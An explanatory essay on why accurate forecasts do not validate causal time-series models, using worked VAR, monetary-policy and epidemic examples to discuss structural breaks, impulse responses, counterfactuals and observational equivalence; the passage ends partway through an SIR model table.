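# Why accurate forecasts do not validate a scientific time-series model, and what impulse responses, counterfactuals and stability tests add

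## What a time-series model is and what it can be asked to do

A time-series model is a mathematical description of how one or more quantities, measured at successive moments, depend on their own past and on one another. Economists fit such models to inflation and unemployment, hydrologists to rainfall and river flow, and epidemiologists to weekly case counts. The model may be a single equation or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. In either case it represents the data-generating process, the real and usually unknown mechanism that produced the recorded series.

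Scientists want forecasts from time-series models, but they also want to know how the system works, often because somebody intends to change it. In *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series*, Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge (2026) argue that accurate prediction is necessary for a model's credibility but not sufficient for scientific explanation. They study short country-by-country records of democracy, and warn that flexible neural models that forecast well can respond to a small disturbance with wild swings or with effects that change sign. Researchers disagree about what else to check and how much the checks prove. A model with two equations is enough to illustrate the few concepts involved.

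### Two equations for an economy

Suppose a researcher records, every quarter, an economy's output and the interest rate that its central bank sets, and measures each as a distance from its long-run average, so that zero means normal. A model of that record might look like this (the numbers are purely illustrative):

output now = 0.8 × output last quarter − 0.2 × rate last quarter + e

rate now = 0.3 × output last quarter + 0.7 × rate last quarter + u

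In this model, output keeps four fifths of the previous quarter's boom or slump and loses a fifth of a point for every point the interest rate was above normal. The interest rate also persists from quarter to quarter, and it rises by 0.3 points for each point of boom, since central banks tend to raise rates during booms. The terms e and u contain everything that past values of the two series do not account for.

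This is a vector autoregression (VAR), a model that predicts each of several variables from the recent past of all of them. It has two variables and one "lag", because its equations use values from only the previous quarter. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, credit the econometrician Christopher Sims with bringing the method into macroeconomics in 1980. Their example has four lags and three variables: US inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate, which is the interest rate that the US central bank steers. They call the leftover terms "surprise" movements.

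The researcher estimates the coefficients, such as 0.8, from the data by least squares, which means choosing the values for each equation that make the sum of the squared leftovers as small as possible. The number of coefficients grows quickly. A model with K variables and p lags has K + pK² of them, including constants. *Vector autoregressions*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, gives the example of five variables and three lags, which need 80. Nine variables and four lags need 333, or 37 per equation, while Stock and Watson's forty-one years of quarterly data contain only 164 quarters. A model with so many coefficients will fit accidents of the sample as readily as lasting patterns, which statisticians call overfitting.

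### Forecasts and how to score them

To forecast, we set the surprises to zero and run the equations forward. If output is 1 point above normal today and the rate is 2 points above, next quarter's output is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. Running the equations again from those two numbers gives −0.02 and 1.31 for the following quarter, so output is back to about normal within half a year.

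Forecast accuracy is how close such predictions come to later observations that the researcher did not use to fit the model. Those observations must be new because a model can fit old data closely and still predict new data poorly, a problem called overfitting. Stock and Watson fitted their VAR to the data up to a given quarter, made forecasts, then added one more quarter and repeated the process, from 1985 to 2000. They call these forecasts simulated because the exercise imitates what a forecaster would have computed at the time. The imitation is not exact, because they used official statistics as later revised, which no forecaster had at the time.

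The most common measure of error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses. Squaring makes one miss of 4 points count as much as sixteen misses of 1 point. Taking the square root returns the figure to the original units. On this root-mean-squared measure, Stock and Watson's VAR missed the interest rate two years ahead by 1.70 points, compared with 1.92 for an equation using only the rate's own past and 2.18 for a forecast of no change. For inflation two years ahead, all three had an error of 0.75, so the VAR did no better than assuming no change. An error figure therefore means little without a naive forecast's error for comparison.

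Many forecasts assign probabilities to a range of possible outcomes. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts* (2017) gives the Bank of England's inflation projections and the United Nations' population forecasts as examples. Judging such forecasts requires a scoring rule, which turns a forecast distribution and the outcome into a single number. The rule should be strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating the probabilities she believes, as Gneiting and Raftery (2004) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists developed this approach in the 1970s, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

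One such rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the forecast gave to what then happened. Another is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than z, and the term in braces equals 1 when z is at or above y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and for a forecast that names a single value the score is the absolute error. Suppose two bell-shaped forecasts of output are both centred on 0.4, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other of 2. If output comes in at exactly 0.4, the narrow forecast scores 0.12 and the wide one 0.47. If it comes in at 2.4, the narrow forecast scores 1.72 and the wide one 1.20. With the same centre, the narrower forecast scores better only when the outcome falls close to that centre.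 Ecologists also use this score. The contest rules in the Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *How did my forecast perform?* combine the CRPS with a comparison against a simple null model.

### What will happen, what if we act, and why

All these measures bear only on what will happen. A central banker deciding whether to raise rates wants to know what will happen if the bank does, and a historian of the last recession wants to know why it happened.

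A variable can help predict an outcome even if changing it would not improve that outcome. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, give the example of patients with heart failure. An earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death among them, but nobody would suggest keeping patients out of hospital to save them. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, write the forecaster's task as finding the function f that minimizes the average loss between the outcome Y and the prediction f(X). Someone deciding on a treatment instead needs the average of Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. Each patient is either treated or not, so the record never holds both outcomes for the same patient, and a small forecasting loss does not supply the missing one.

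The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses at length a standard example from philosophy. Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings rain, so the needle predicts rain well, but pushing the needle down by hand will not make it rain. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of all days and on 70 per cent of days when the needle is low. Observing a low needle then raises the chance of rain from 30 to 70 per cent, while setting the needle low leaves it at 30, because the needle's position no longer depends on the air pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with a "do" operator, so P(rain | needle low) is 0.7 and P(rain | do(needle low)) is 0.3.

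An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. It must be independent of the other causes of the outcome, and it must affect the outcome only through that variable. Someone who reads the air pressure and then moves a barometer's needle to match it violates the first condition, because air pressure also affects rain, and the needle will predict rain exactly as before. Central banks violate the same condition whenever they meet, because they choose the interest rate after looking at the state of the economy. The 0.3 in the second equation represents this response. A long history of interest rates and output therefore can't be treated as a series of experiments.

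A shock is a change in a variable that the system's own past does not account for. In the two equations, shocks enter through e and u. An impulse response is the difference over time between a system's path with a one-off shock and its path without it. If a one-off shock raises the rate by one point, output in the model is 0.2 points lower after one quarter than it would have been without the shock, 0.30 lower after two and 0.33 lower after three, and then the effect fades. These figures are calculated from the equations. Whether the economy would respond the same way depends on identification, the assumptions or outside information that make it possible to single out one causal effect from the data.

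A regime is a period in which the rules or conditions governing the system stay the same, such as the years when a central bank responds to booms in one settled way. Stock and Watson distinguish a surprise move in the interest rate from a change in the rule for setting it. They consider the rule change much harder to analyse, because households and firms may form new expectations, and the first equation may then shift along with the second.

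A counterfactual trajectory is the path a system would have taken under a different policy, input or history. If the rate had stayed at its average all along, the equations would give output of 0.8 and then 0.64 for the next two quarters, instead of 0.4 and −0.02. Such a trajectory helps explain why something happened. In this case, the boom ended early because rates were high. The explanation may be incomplete, since Hernán and colleagues point out that a randomised trial can measure the effect of a treatment while the mechanism remains unknown.

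They also describe a setting in which a model that can forecast can also guide action. A program that plays the board game Go can predict what will follow from any move, including moves nobody has made, because the rules are known and it can play as many games against itself as needed. Engineers who work with well-understood physical laws are sometimes in a similar position, but economists and epidemiologists seldom are.

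### Explanatory and predictive modelling

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling, which includes forecasting over time, as the use of a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. The explanatory modeller starts from a theory of how one thing causes another and wants the fitted equation to match it, whereas the predictive modeller wants good predictions and may not care what the equation looks like.

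Explanation and forecasting can require different variables. An equation that relates this month's airfares to this month's oil price may be a sound way to study how oil prices affect fares. But Shmueli notes that it is useless for forecasting next month's fares, because next month's oil price is not yet known.

A less obvious conflict comes from the arithmetic of error. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of

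noise + bias² + estimation variance

where the noise is what even a perfect model would miss, the bias comes from having the wrong equation, and the estimation variance comes from having only a limited sample from which to work out the coefficients. An explanatory modeller tries to get rid of the bias. A forecaster cares about the total, and will gladly accept a wrong equation if its coefficients are steadier. Shmueli quotes a result for when this pays. Leaving out a predictor that truly matters improves the forecasts, on average, if the noise variance is larger than the squared coefficient times the sum, over the sample, of the squared part of that predictor which the other predictors do not account for.

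This applies to the output equation, where the true effect of the interest rate is −0.2. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and the part of the interest rate that output does not explain has a variance of 1.25. Each quarter of data then contributes about 0.04 × 1.25 = 0.05, so it takes roughly twenty quarters to reach 1. With less than about five years of data, the equation without the interest rate forecasts better. A researcher who chose the model by its forecasts would wrongly conclude that monetary policy has no effect on output.

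More data removes that problem, but not the one with the barometer. Someone who only watched the needle could record it for a century without learning what happens when someone moves it by hand.

Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate dimensions rather than opposites. A model may do well or badly on each, and she thinks researchers should report both. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, for example, served navigators long after astronomers had abandoned it. Darwin's theory of evolution is, in her view, a scientific advance that nobody can test for predictive accuracy. Her point about evolution is slightly at odds with Zaytsev and colleagues' claim that accuracy is necessary. Their demand seems reasonable for models that routinely produce forecasts, provided one remembers that a false equation can forecast better than the true one when the record is short.

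Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a forecasting model also has the causes right. Mathematical arguments show what forecasts could establish, even in principle. In simulations, researchers specify the true process themselves and check whether a method recovers it. With a model already fitted to real data, they can change its inputs, shocks or conditions and examine how it responds, and they can check whether the effects it estimates held when real conditions changed. When an experiment or a policy has altered the system from outside, they can compare the effect the model predicts with what happened.

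## The case for judging models by their forecasts, and the econometricians' reply

Forecasts make an attractive test because the modeller commits to a number before anyone knows the outcome. The next few observations will usually expose an overfitted model. When several teams forecast the same quantity on the same date, outsiders can see who came closest without understanding the models or trusting the people who built them.

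Economists have another reason to judge models by their forecasts. Many central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the course of a whole economy from assumptions about how households and firms plan ahead, with random shocks added. Researchers often estimate these models by Bayesian methods, which combine the data with the researcher's prior beliefs about the coefficients, so a model can look sound mainly because those beliefs were strong. Minford, Xu and Zhou (2015), in *How good are out of sample forecasting tests on DSGE models?*, recall that this worry led Smets and Wouters to compare forecasts from their 2007 model of the US economy, now a standard reference, with those from a VAR.

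### Prediction as the test of understanding

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) called the comparison of predictions with experience "the only relevant test" of a hypothesis. He held that experience can never prove a hypothesis, but that one that has survived many chances to fail deserves confidence. By prediction he meant more than forecasting. If a hypothesis and other known facts imply that something must have happened in 1906, checking the records also tests the hypothesis. He also wanted economics to predict the consequences of a change in circumstances. For example, supporters of a minimum wage predict that it will reduce poverty, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. A model could forecast next year's poverty rate very well without settling that dispute.

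The philosopher Robert Northcott (2017), in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, defends forecasting with two success stories, one of which is the 2012 US presidential election. Poll aggregators combine many opinion polls and correct for their biases, without a theory of why people vote as they do. Just before the vote, several of them named the winner in every state and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's national share. Bookmakers still gave his opponent, Mitt Romney, about an 18 per cent chance of winning.

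Political scientists have also built models from the "fundamentals", meaning general causes such as economic growth and incumbency. The best of these miss the incumbent party's vote share by 2 to 3 points on average, and so miss the gap between the candidates by about 5. The most heavily weighted model even uses the president's approval rating, which comes from polls. The modellers have fewer than twenty elections with good data, and they choose different causes. One uses GDP growth, while another uses disposable income and military deaths abroad. Northcott concludes that such models do not even partially explain who wins.

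His other case is weather forecasting, where by 2012 seven-day forecasts were as reliable as three-day forecasts had been twenty years earlier, although the models' core physics had not changed. The gains came from satellites, faster computers, running about fifty simulations at once, and much trial and error. Forecasters at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts doubled the height of mountains when modelling their drag on moving air, because realistic heights gave worse results. They also tried linking the atmosphere to the ocean, but left the link out because it made the results slightly worse.

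Northcott's rule is "No empirical success, no explanation". He interprets success broadly, so an experiment elsewhere or a careful study of a past event can supply it. He also admits that the weather forecasters, who judge each adjustment by the accuracy of the whole model, can seldom tell what any single part contributes. That makes it hard to claim that things would have gone differently if one factor had been different. His argument supports forecasting as a way to start on a hard problem, but he acknowledges that it does not show that a successful forecasting model has the causes right.

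The ecologists Houlahan, McKinney and colleagues (2017) go further, arguing in *The priority of prediction in ecological understanding* that prediction is the only way to demonstrate scientific understanding. Houlahan (2017), in *Using predictive ability to measure ecological understanding*, proposes to measure understanding by where a model's prediction error falls between the errors that correspond to minimum and maximum understanding. But someone who predicts rain from a barometer would score quite well on that measure without knowing what causes rain. Maris, Huneman and colleagues, in *Prediction in ecology*, avoid this difficulty by separating predictions that test a theory from predictions that help policymakers anticipate the future. They point out that the obstacles to prediction affect the two differently.

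The statisticians McDonald and Shalizi make a more careful argument in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022), where their simulations cast doubt on the Smets and Wouters model. They grant that a model can forecast well and be hopeless at predicting the effects of an intervention. But they argue that a model with the right causal structure, which can predict the effects of an untried policy, should certainly be able to predict what happens when nobody intervenes. On this view, bad forecasts count heavily against a causal model, even though good forecasts do not confirm it. They direct this argument at economists who excuse the poor forecasts of DSGE models on the grounds that the models are meant for policy.

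### Good models with bad forecasts, and bad models with good ones

Since the 1980s, the econometrician David Hendry and several co-authors have disputed both halves of the case for forecasts. In *Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance*, Clements and Hendry (2005) reject the idea that forecasts of new data are the "gold standard" for evaluating models in general. Their example is a 1998 paper on US unemployment by Carruth, Hooker and Oswald, who suggested that their model's good forecasts supported the theory behind it. In that theory, firms pay more than the going wage to get more effort from their workers.

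Castle and Hendry (2011), in *On not evaluating economic models by forecast outcomes*, classify models by whether they validly describe the data-generating process and whether they forecast well. All four combinations occur.

| | Forecasts well | Forecasts badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid model** | The right equation, while conditions stay the same | Newton's laws and the flight of Apollo 13 |
| **Invalid model** | Ptolemy's astronomy | A poor description of the past that also misses the future |

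NASA predicted that Apollo 13 would land on the Moon. The forecast failed because an oxygen tank exploded, which the calculation had not allowed for, so the failure was not evidence against Newton's laws. Ptolemy's system, by contrast, forecast well despite being wrong. The planets kept moving as they always had, so it predicted their future positions about as accurately as it fitted their past ones.

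The same holds for any series whose average behaviour does not change. Least squares finds the best predictor that the chosen variables allow, even if a cause is missing from the list. The missing cause makes the errors larger, but they were already larger in the old data, so the new errors are about the size expected. Castle and Hendry note, however, citing Aris Spanos, that Ptolemy's errors were larger than those of Copernicus's system and followed a pattern. A close look at the errors can therefore expose a wrong model even when its average score is respectable.

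A valid model can also fail a forecasting test because the data are wrong. Official statistics for the latest quarter may contain errors, so the forecast starts from the wrong values. The first published figure for the outcome may also be wrong, making a good forecast look bad until statisticians revise the figure.

### Where forecast errors come from

Castle and Hendry use a taxonomy to sort forecast errors by their source. They take a series that depends on its own last value and on one outside cause, and subtract a model's forecast from the outcome. Some parts of the error arise because the normal levels of the variables, or the coefficients, have changed since the data ended. Others arise because the model was wrong from the start, or was right but estimated on too little data. Measurement errors and a wrong guess about the outside cause can also contribute, and the last part is the unforeseeable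 random shock. Even this small system has sixteen possible individual problems, which can occur together.

Hendry and his co-authors use "forecast failure" for forecasts that are much worse than the model's past record would lead anyone to expect. Most of the sixteen problems do not cause it. The main culprit is a shift in a mean, the normal level to which a series keeps returning. The algebra is short if we drop the outside cause. Let μ be the mean, ρ the share of any departure from the mean that survives into the next period, and ε the random shock, and let stars mark the values after a change. For a forecast made just before the change, the error is

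(1 − ρ*)(μ* − μ) + (ρ* − ρ)(latest value − μ) + ε

The first term has the same size and sign whatever the latest value is. The second is proportional to the latest value's distance from the old mean, which is positive in some periods and negative in others, so it averages out. In later periods the model keeps forecasting a return to a level the series has permanently left, so its errors keep the same sign.

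Castle and Hendry consider a ρ that doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while the mean stays at zero. Although the model now describes the system poorly, its typical forecast error grows by only about 9 per cent at first, and by about 20 per cent once the series has settled into its new behaviour. Now suppose ρ doubles in a series with a constant of 6, so that each value is initially 6 plus 0.4 times the last one. The mean jumps from 10 to 30. The first forecast is 4 too low on average, and the shortfall grows to 12 as the series climbs. In both cases the model was exactly right until the change, and the same coefficient changed by the same amount, but the forecasts fail badly only when the mean is not zero. Castle and Hendry add that the mean of an economic series often depends on arbitrary units, and that leaving out the outside cause would hardly have altered the failure.

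Forecasts are therefore very sensitive to one kind of change and barely affected by another, which may matter more to a policymaker. Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, simulated a two-variable VAR in which three of the four coefficients changed sign halfway through 120 observations, while the means stayed at zero. Even at their most sensitive, the tests for a break detected it in fewer than a quarter of the 1,000 simulated records. A single VAR fitted to the whole record mixed the two regimes. Its impulse responses sometimes resembled those of the first half and sometimes those of the second, so a policymaker relying on them could get the sign of an effect wrong.

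### When a normal level falls

Suppose that an economy's output is 10 minus the policy interest rate, plus noise, and that the central bank keeps the rate at 0. Then an unforeseen event, such as a banking crisis, lowers the 10 to 6. One economist forecasts with the causal equation, which was correct until then. Another predicts that next quarter's output will equal this quarter's. Ignoring the noise, their forecasts perform as follows.

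| | Output | Causal model: forecast | Causal model: error | "No change": forecast | "No change": error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Quarter of the fall | 6 | 10 | −4 | 10 | −4 |
| Every later quarter | 6 | 10 | −4 | 6 | 0 |

Noise makes the "no change" forecast a little worse than the table suggests, because the forecast's error includes the random parts of both the current quarter and the next. After the fall, its average squared error is twice the variance of the noise, while the causal model's is that variance plus the square of the shift. "No change" is therefore more accurate whenever the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. Hendry and Mizon derive this condition for the simplest case, a constant mean plus noise, and add that the comparison is more complicated when a series depends on its own past. If the noise has a standard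 deviation of 1, the averages are 2 for "no change" and 17 for the causal model. Even over twenty quarters, with the fall affecting only the last four, "no change" has the lower average squared error, 2.8 against 4.2.

The bank now asks what would happen if it raised the rate by 1. The causal model implies that output would be 1 lower than otherwise, which is right, because output would fall from 6 to 5. The "no change" method contains no interest rate, so it implies an effect of 0. The example assumes that the causal model has this effect right, because nobody could have learned it from a record in which the rate never moved.

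Forecasters often repair a failing model with an intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. The causal model's latest error is −4, so the corrected forecast is 10 − 4 = 6. As long as the rate stays at 0, the corrected model's forecasts are identical to those of "no change", even when the data are noisy, but the bank still gets the answer −1 from it. The correction turns very poor forecasts into good ones without changing the policy advice. Hendry and Mizon conclude that forecast accuracy is a bad basis for choosing a model for policy.

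In *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (2001), they recommend using both methods. The bank would start from the "no change" forecast of 6 and add the causal model's estimate of the effect of the rise, −1, to get 5, which is correct. Averaging the two forecasts, a common practice, would not work here, because the uncorrected causal model gives 9 and the average would be 7.5.

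The causal model need not be perfect to be useful. In another of their examples, the exchange rate determines output at first, but then the interest rate takes over without the forecaster knowing. The old model's estimate of the effect of a rate change is now out of date, but it is still closer to the truth than an estimate of zero if it has the right sign and is less than double the true effect. Those conditions can fail if the policy change alters the effect itself, as the economist Robert Lucas warned that it may.

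Something like this happened in the 1980s to British models of the demand for narrow money, which is roughly cash plus the bank balances that people can spend at once. The models measured the cost of holding money by the interest that people could earn elsewhere. From 1984 the law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, and within about six quarters the rate on those accounts rose from zero to near the competing rate, which was then about 12 per cent a year. Narrow money grew by more than 40 per cent over a couple of years, and the models forecast badly for years. But when researchers measured the cost correctly, as the difference between the two interest rates, the same equations with the same coefficients forecast well. Forecasts that assumed unchanged growth also did well, but they contained no information about why people had moved their money.

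### How much a forecasting contest can detect

How rival forecasts rank on accuracy also depends on which quantity is scored. Suppose output turns out to be 0 in every quarter. One forecaster predicts 3 throughout, while another alternates between 2 and −2. The second forecaster is more accurate on the level of output, with a mean squared error of 4 against 9. From the second quarter on, however, the first forecaster predicts every quarterly change exactly, while the second is wrong by 4 each time. Castle and Hendry give a similar example with simulated data, and remark that it is odd for a gold standard to have no single measure of the gold's quality.

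Minford and colleagues asked how often a forecasting contest would expose a wrong model even if no break occurred. They treated the Smets and Wouters model as the truth and generated 1,000 artificial histories from it, each 200 quarters long. They made false models by moving its coefficients alternately up and down by a fixed percentage. Each false model and a simple VAR then forecast the last 67 quarters of each history. They rejected a model if its errors, relative to the VAR's, were larger than the true model's would be in 95 per cent of histories.

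They compared this with a test called indirect inference, which uses the data already in hand. A researcher simulates many samples from the model and checks whether the patterns in the real data, as summarised by a small VAR, fall within the range of the simulated ones. Judged jointly on output growth, inflation and the interest rate, the two tests caught the false models in these percentages of cases:

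| Coefficients wrong by | Forecasts one year ahead | Forecasts two years ahead | Indirect inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.4 | 5.2 | 52.1 |
| 7% | 22.9 | 6.6 | 99.4 |
| 10% | 36.2 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 15% | 73.8 | 29.5 | 100 |
| 20% | 99.8 | 90.7 | 100 |

On average, a model whose coefficients were 7 per cent wrong forecast as well as the VAR a year ahead, and models with smaller coefficient errors beat it. Minford and colleagues suggest that the model's residuals explain this. A wrong model has larger residuals, but the researchers re-estimate how long these persist, and the forecasts carry them forward. This partly offsets the errors in the coefficients, much as an intercept correction does.

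The Smets and Wouters model itself seems to be a case in point. By Minford and colleagues' reckoning, its joint error one year ahead was about 80 per cent of a VAR's, yet in an earlier study by Minford and others it clearly failed the indirect inference test. (The general record of such models is more mixed. In another study the same model beat a VAR at forecasting inflation and lost to a forecast of no change.)

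The experiment shows that forecasting is a weak test of a model, but it does not show that forecasts would miss a model with the wrong causes. A model with every coefficient within 7 per cent of the truth gets the direction of every effect right, and most central banks would welcome it. Minford accepts in *How to measure the quality of macroeconomic models* that a different true model might lead to different conclusions. He also thinks that a model that passes indirect inference would be reliable for judging policy. That does not follow, because the test compares the model only with the observed record, and a rival with different causes might imply the same record.

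### Does a good causal model have to forecast well?

McDonald and Shalizi's argument is sound as long as conditions stay the same, as Hendry and Mizon accept. If means and variances are constant, a model built on the actual causes will forecast better than one that is not, at least with enough data to estimate it, and it will seldom do much worse than its past fit suggests. The argument fails after an unforeseen break. In the economy whose output fell from 10 to 6, the equation still had the cause right and gave the right answer about the interest rate, but its forecasts were less accurate than those of a method that contained no causes.

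People use "forecast" to mean two things. One is a prediction given known inputs, such as what output will be if the interest rate is 1 and everything outside the model stays the same. The other is an unconditional forecast of next year's output, which also requires the forecaster to foresee next year's interest rate, the next banking crisis and everything else that affects output. In Hendry and Mizon's example, a model of a country's tax and benefit system may accurately predict how much revenue a change in the basic tax rate will bring in, but still forecast total revenue badly because consumer spending and inflation changed unexpectedly.

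The first kind of accuracy seems necessary. If the inputs are right and nothing outside the model has changed, a model that gets the consequences wrong is flawed. The second kind is not necessary, because a break can ruin the forecasts of a model whose causal claims remain true.

Anyone with a failing model can blame an unforeseen break. The money-demand researchers had a better defence because they identified and measured what had changed. Castle and Hendry say something similar about Apollo 13, where NASA's methods forecast the spacecraft's new path almost immediately after the explosion. But they warn that a quick recovery alone is weak evidence, since an intercept correction will make almost any model appear to recover quickly. The evidence in the money-demand case was that the old coefficients worked unchanged once the equation contained the right interest rate.

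Sometimes a forecast failure does reflect a fault in the model. If the mean of some outside cause shifts, a model that omits the cause will fail, while one that includes it can keep forecasting well. Castle and Hendry stress that this is one possible explanation among dozens, so the failure is a reason to investigate. Hendry and Mizon concede that the case for continuing to use econometric models probably depends on their forecasting reasonably well compared with competitors. If a model forecasts badly for years and nobody can identify a change that accounts for it, Northcott's complaint about the election models applies, and the model's causal claims need other support.

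## Models that forecast identically and disagree about causes

Comparing two models' forecasts can favour one causal claim over another only if the forecasts differ. As long as conditions stay the same, some pairs of models make identical forecasts with identical errors, however long the record, but imply different outcomes if somebody intervened.

Econometricians call such models observationally equivalent. Beyer and Farmer (2008), in *What We Don't Know About the Monetary Transmission Mechanism*, use Thomas Rothenberg's definition. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the observed variables, and a structure is identifiable if no other structure under consideration is equivalent to it. So whether the data can single out a causal claim depends on which alternatives the researcher considers. She can always get a unique answer by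 ruling out the alternatives in advance, but then the answer comes partly from her assumptions.

### Which variable moves first

Suppose two series, x and y, follow a VAR with these rules:

x now = 0.5 × x last period + e

y now = 0.3 × x last period + 0.4 × y last period + u

The surprises e and u each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6, so when x comes in above its forecast, y usually does too. This may be because x affects y within the same period, or because y affects x. Each pair of equations below expresses one of these explanations, using uncorrelated shocks s and w that each have a variance of 1.

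If x acts first:

x now = 0.5 × x last period + s

y now = 0.6 × x now + 0.4 × y last period + 0.8 × w

If y acts first:

y now = 0.3 × x last period + 0.4 × y last period + w

x now = 0.6 × y now + 0.32 × x last period − 0.24 × y last period + 0.8 × s

The equations look different, but they make the same forecasts. Suppose x and y are both 1 today. With the shocks at zero, the x-first equations give x = 0.5 next period, and then y = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7. The y-first equations give y = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and then x = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.5. The forecast errors also have the same variances and covariance. In the x-first version, the error is s for x and 0.6s + 0.8w for y, so the variances are 1 and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance is 0.6. The y-first version swaps the roles of x and y, which gives the same values. If the shocks are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the two versions give the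 same probability to every possible record, so no scoring rule can rank them.

They differ in how y responds to a shock to x of one standard deviation:

| | At once | One period later | Two periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| x acts first | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| y acts first | 0 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

(A typical shock to x is smaller in the y-first version, 0.8 instead of 1, because some of the surprises in x come from y.)

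Infinitely many other versions of the model give the same forecasts. In *Identification in (Endogenously) Nonlinear SVARs Is Easier Than You Think*, Duffy and Mavroeidis (2026) review the standard result that, for linear models with uncorrelated shocks, the data determine the equations only up to an orthogonal matrix. With two variables, this matrix is a rotation or reflection that mixes the two shocks. One such rotation gives a shock that raises x by 0.6 and immediately lowers y by 0.28, so the data don't determine even the sign of the effect. To pick one version, a researcher with p variables needs p(p − 1)/2 further assumptions, which is 1 for two variables and 36 for nine. Economists base these assumptions on the timing of shocks, the signs of their effects, or outside measurements that track one shock. Duffy and Mavroeidis prove that exactly the same ambiguity remains in a broad class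 of nonlinear models.

If the shocks are independent and not Gaussian, however, a researcher can tell from the record which version is right. For example, the shocks might usually be small but occasionally huge. In the x-first version, a huge shock to x also moves y by 0.6 times as much, while a huge shock to y leaves x unchanged. In the y-first version, a huge shock to y moves x but a huge shock to x leaves y unchanged, so the extreme points on a plot of the surprises would lie along different lines. This helps only if the researcher has good reason to think the shocks are independent, since uncorrelated shocks can still tend to be large at the same time.

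### Two theories of money

Models can be observationally equivalent even when nobody disputes the order of events. In the 1970s, economists disagreed about whether a central bank could smooth out booms and slumps by adjusting the money supply. Some thought that any change in money affects output. Others thought that people foresee the bank's systematic policy and adjust prices and wages in advance, so only unforeseen changes affect output. Thomas Sargent showed that data from a single policy regime cannot distinguish the two views, first in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1976) and again in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*.

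A small example with made-up numbers shows how it works. The bank creates money when output is low:

money now = −0.4 × output last quarter + ε

By the first theory, all money matters:

output now = 0.6 × output last quarter + 0.5 × money last quarter + u

People who know the bank's rule expected last quarter's money to be −0.4 × output two quarters ago, and the rest, ε, was unforeseen. Splitting money into these two parts turns the first theory's equation into this one:

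output now = 0.6 × output last quarter − 0.2 × output two quarters ago + 0.5 × unforeseen money last quarter + u

A believer in the second theory would write this equation, in which only unforeseen money appears and the −0.2 looks like a feature of the economy. The leftover term u is the same in every quarter under both theories, so the two equations fit and forecast equally well.

Suppose the bank stops responding to output. If the first equation keeps its form, the −0.2 disappears, because it came from the bank's rule, and the variance of output rises by an eighth. If the second equation keeps its form, the −0.2 stays and output behaves as before. More generally, Sargent showed that the best policy responds to the state of the economy if the first equation keeps its form, while all predictable rules work equally well if the second does.

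Sargent concluded that only a change of regime could provide evidence for choosing between such models. Using postwar US data on money and output, he and Salih Neftci found that the rule for money had changed in 1965. They rejected stability across the break for the first equation (p = 0.002), but could not reject it for the second at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.062). Data from 1919 to 1940, with a break after 1929, gave similar results. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", which is fair, since the second equation only narrowly passed.

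Later models have the same problem. Beyer and Farmer started from a standard "new-Keynesian" model, in which money affects output because some firms cannot change their prices every period. They then built a rival in which money affects output because it is useful in production or because holdings of it influence how much people work. With suitable coefficients, both models imply the same behaviour of output, inflation and the interest rate, but they lead to opposite policy advice. In simple versions of the new-Keynesian model, the central bank should raise its interest rate by more than one point for each extra point of expected inflation, because otherwise self-fulfilling beliefs may add to the economy's swings. In a simple version of the rival model, the central bank prevents such swings by raising the rate by less than one point.

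### An epidemic in its first weeks

In the examples so far, a longer record from the same regime would not help. Sometimes it would, but it would arrive too late. The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model of an epidemic has two parameters. The transmission rate β is the number of people whom one infected person infects per day when everyone is susceptible, and the recovery rate γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. The number infected grows at a daily rate of

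β × (share of people still susceptible) − γ

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so early cases reveal only the difference β − γ. Many pairs of values have the same difference:

| | Slow recovery | Fast recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Recovery rate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average time infectious | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| Early growth per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reproduction number (β/γ) | 3 | 1.5 |
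| Share infected at the peak | 30% | 6% |
| Share infected in the end | 94% | 58% |

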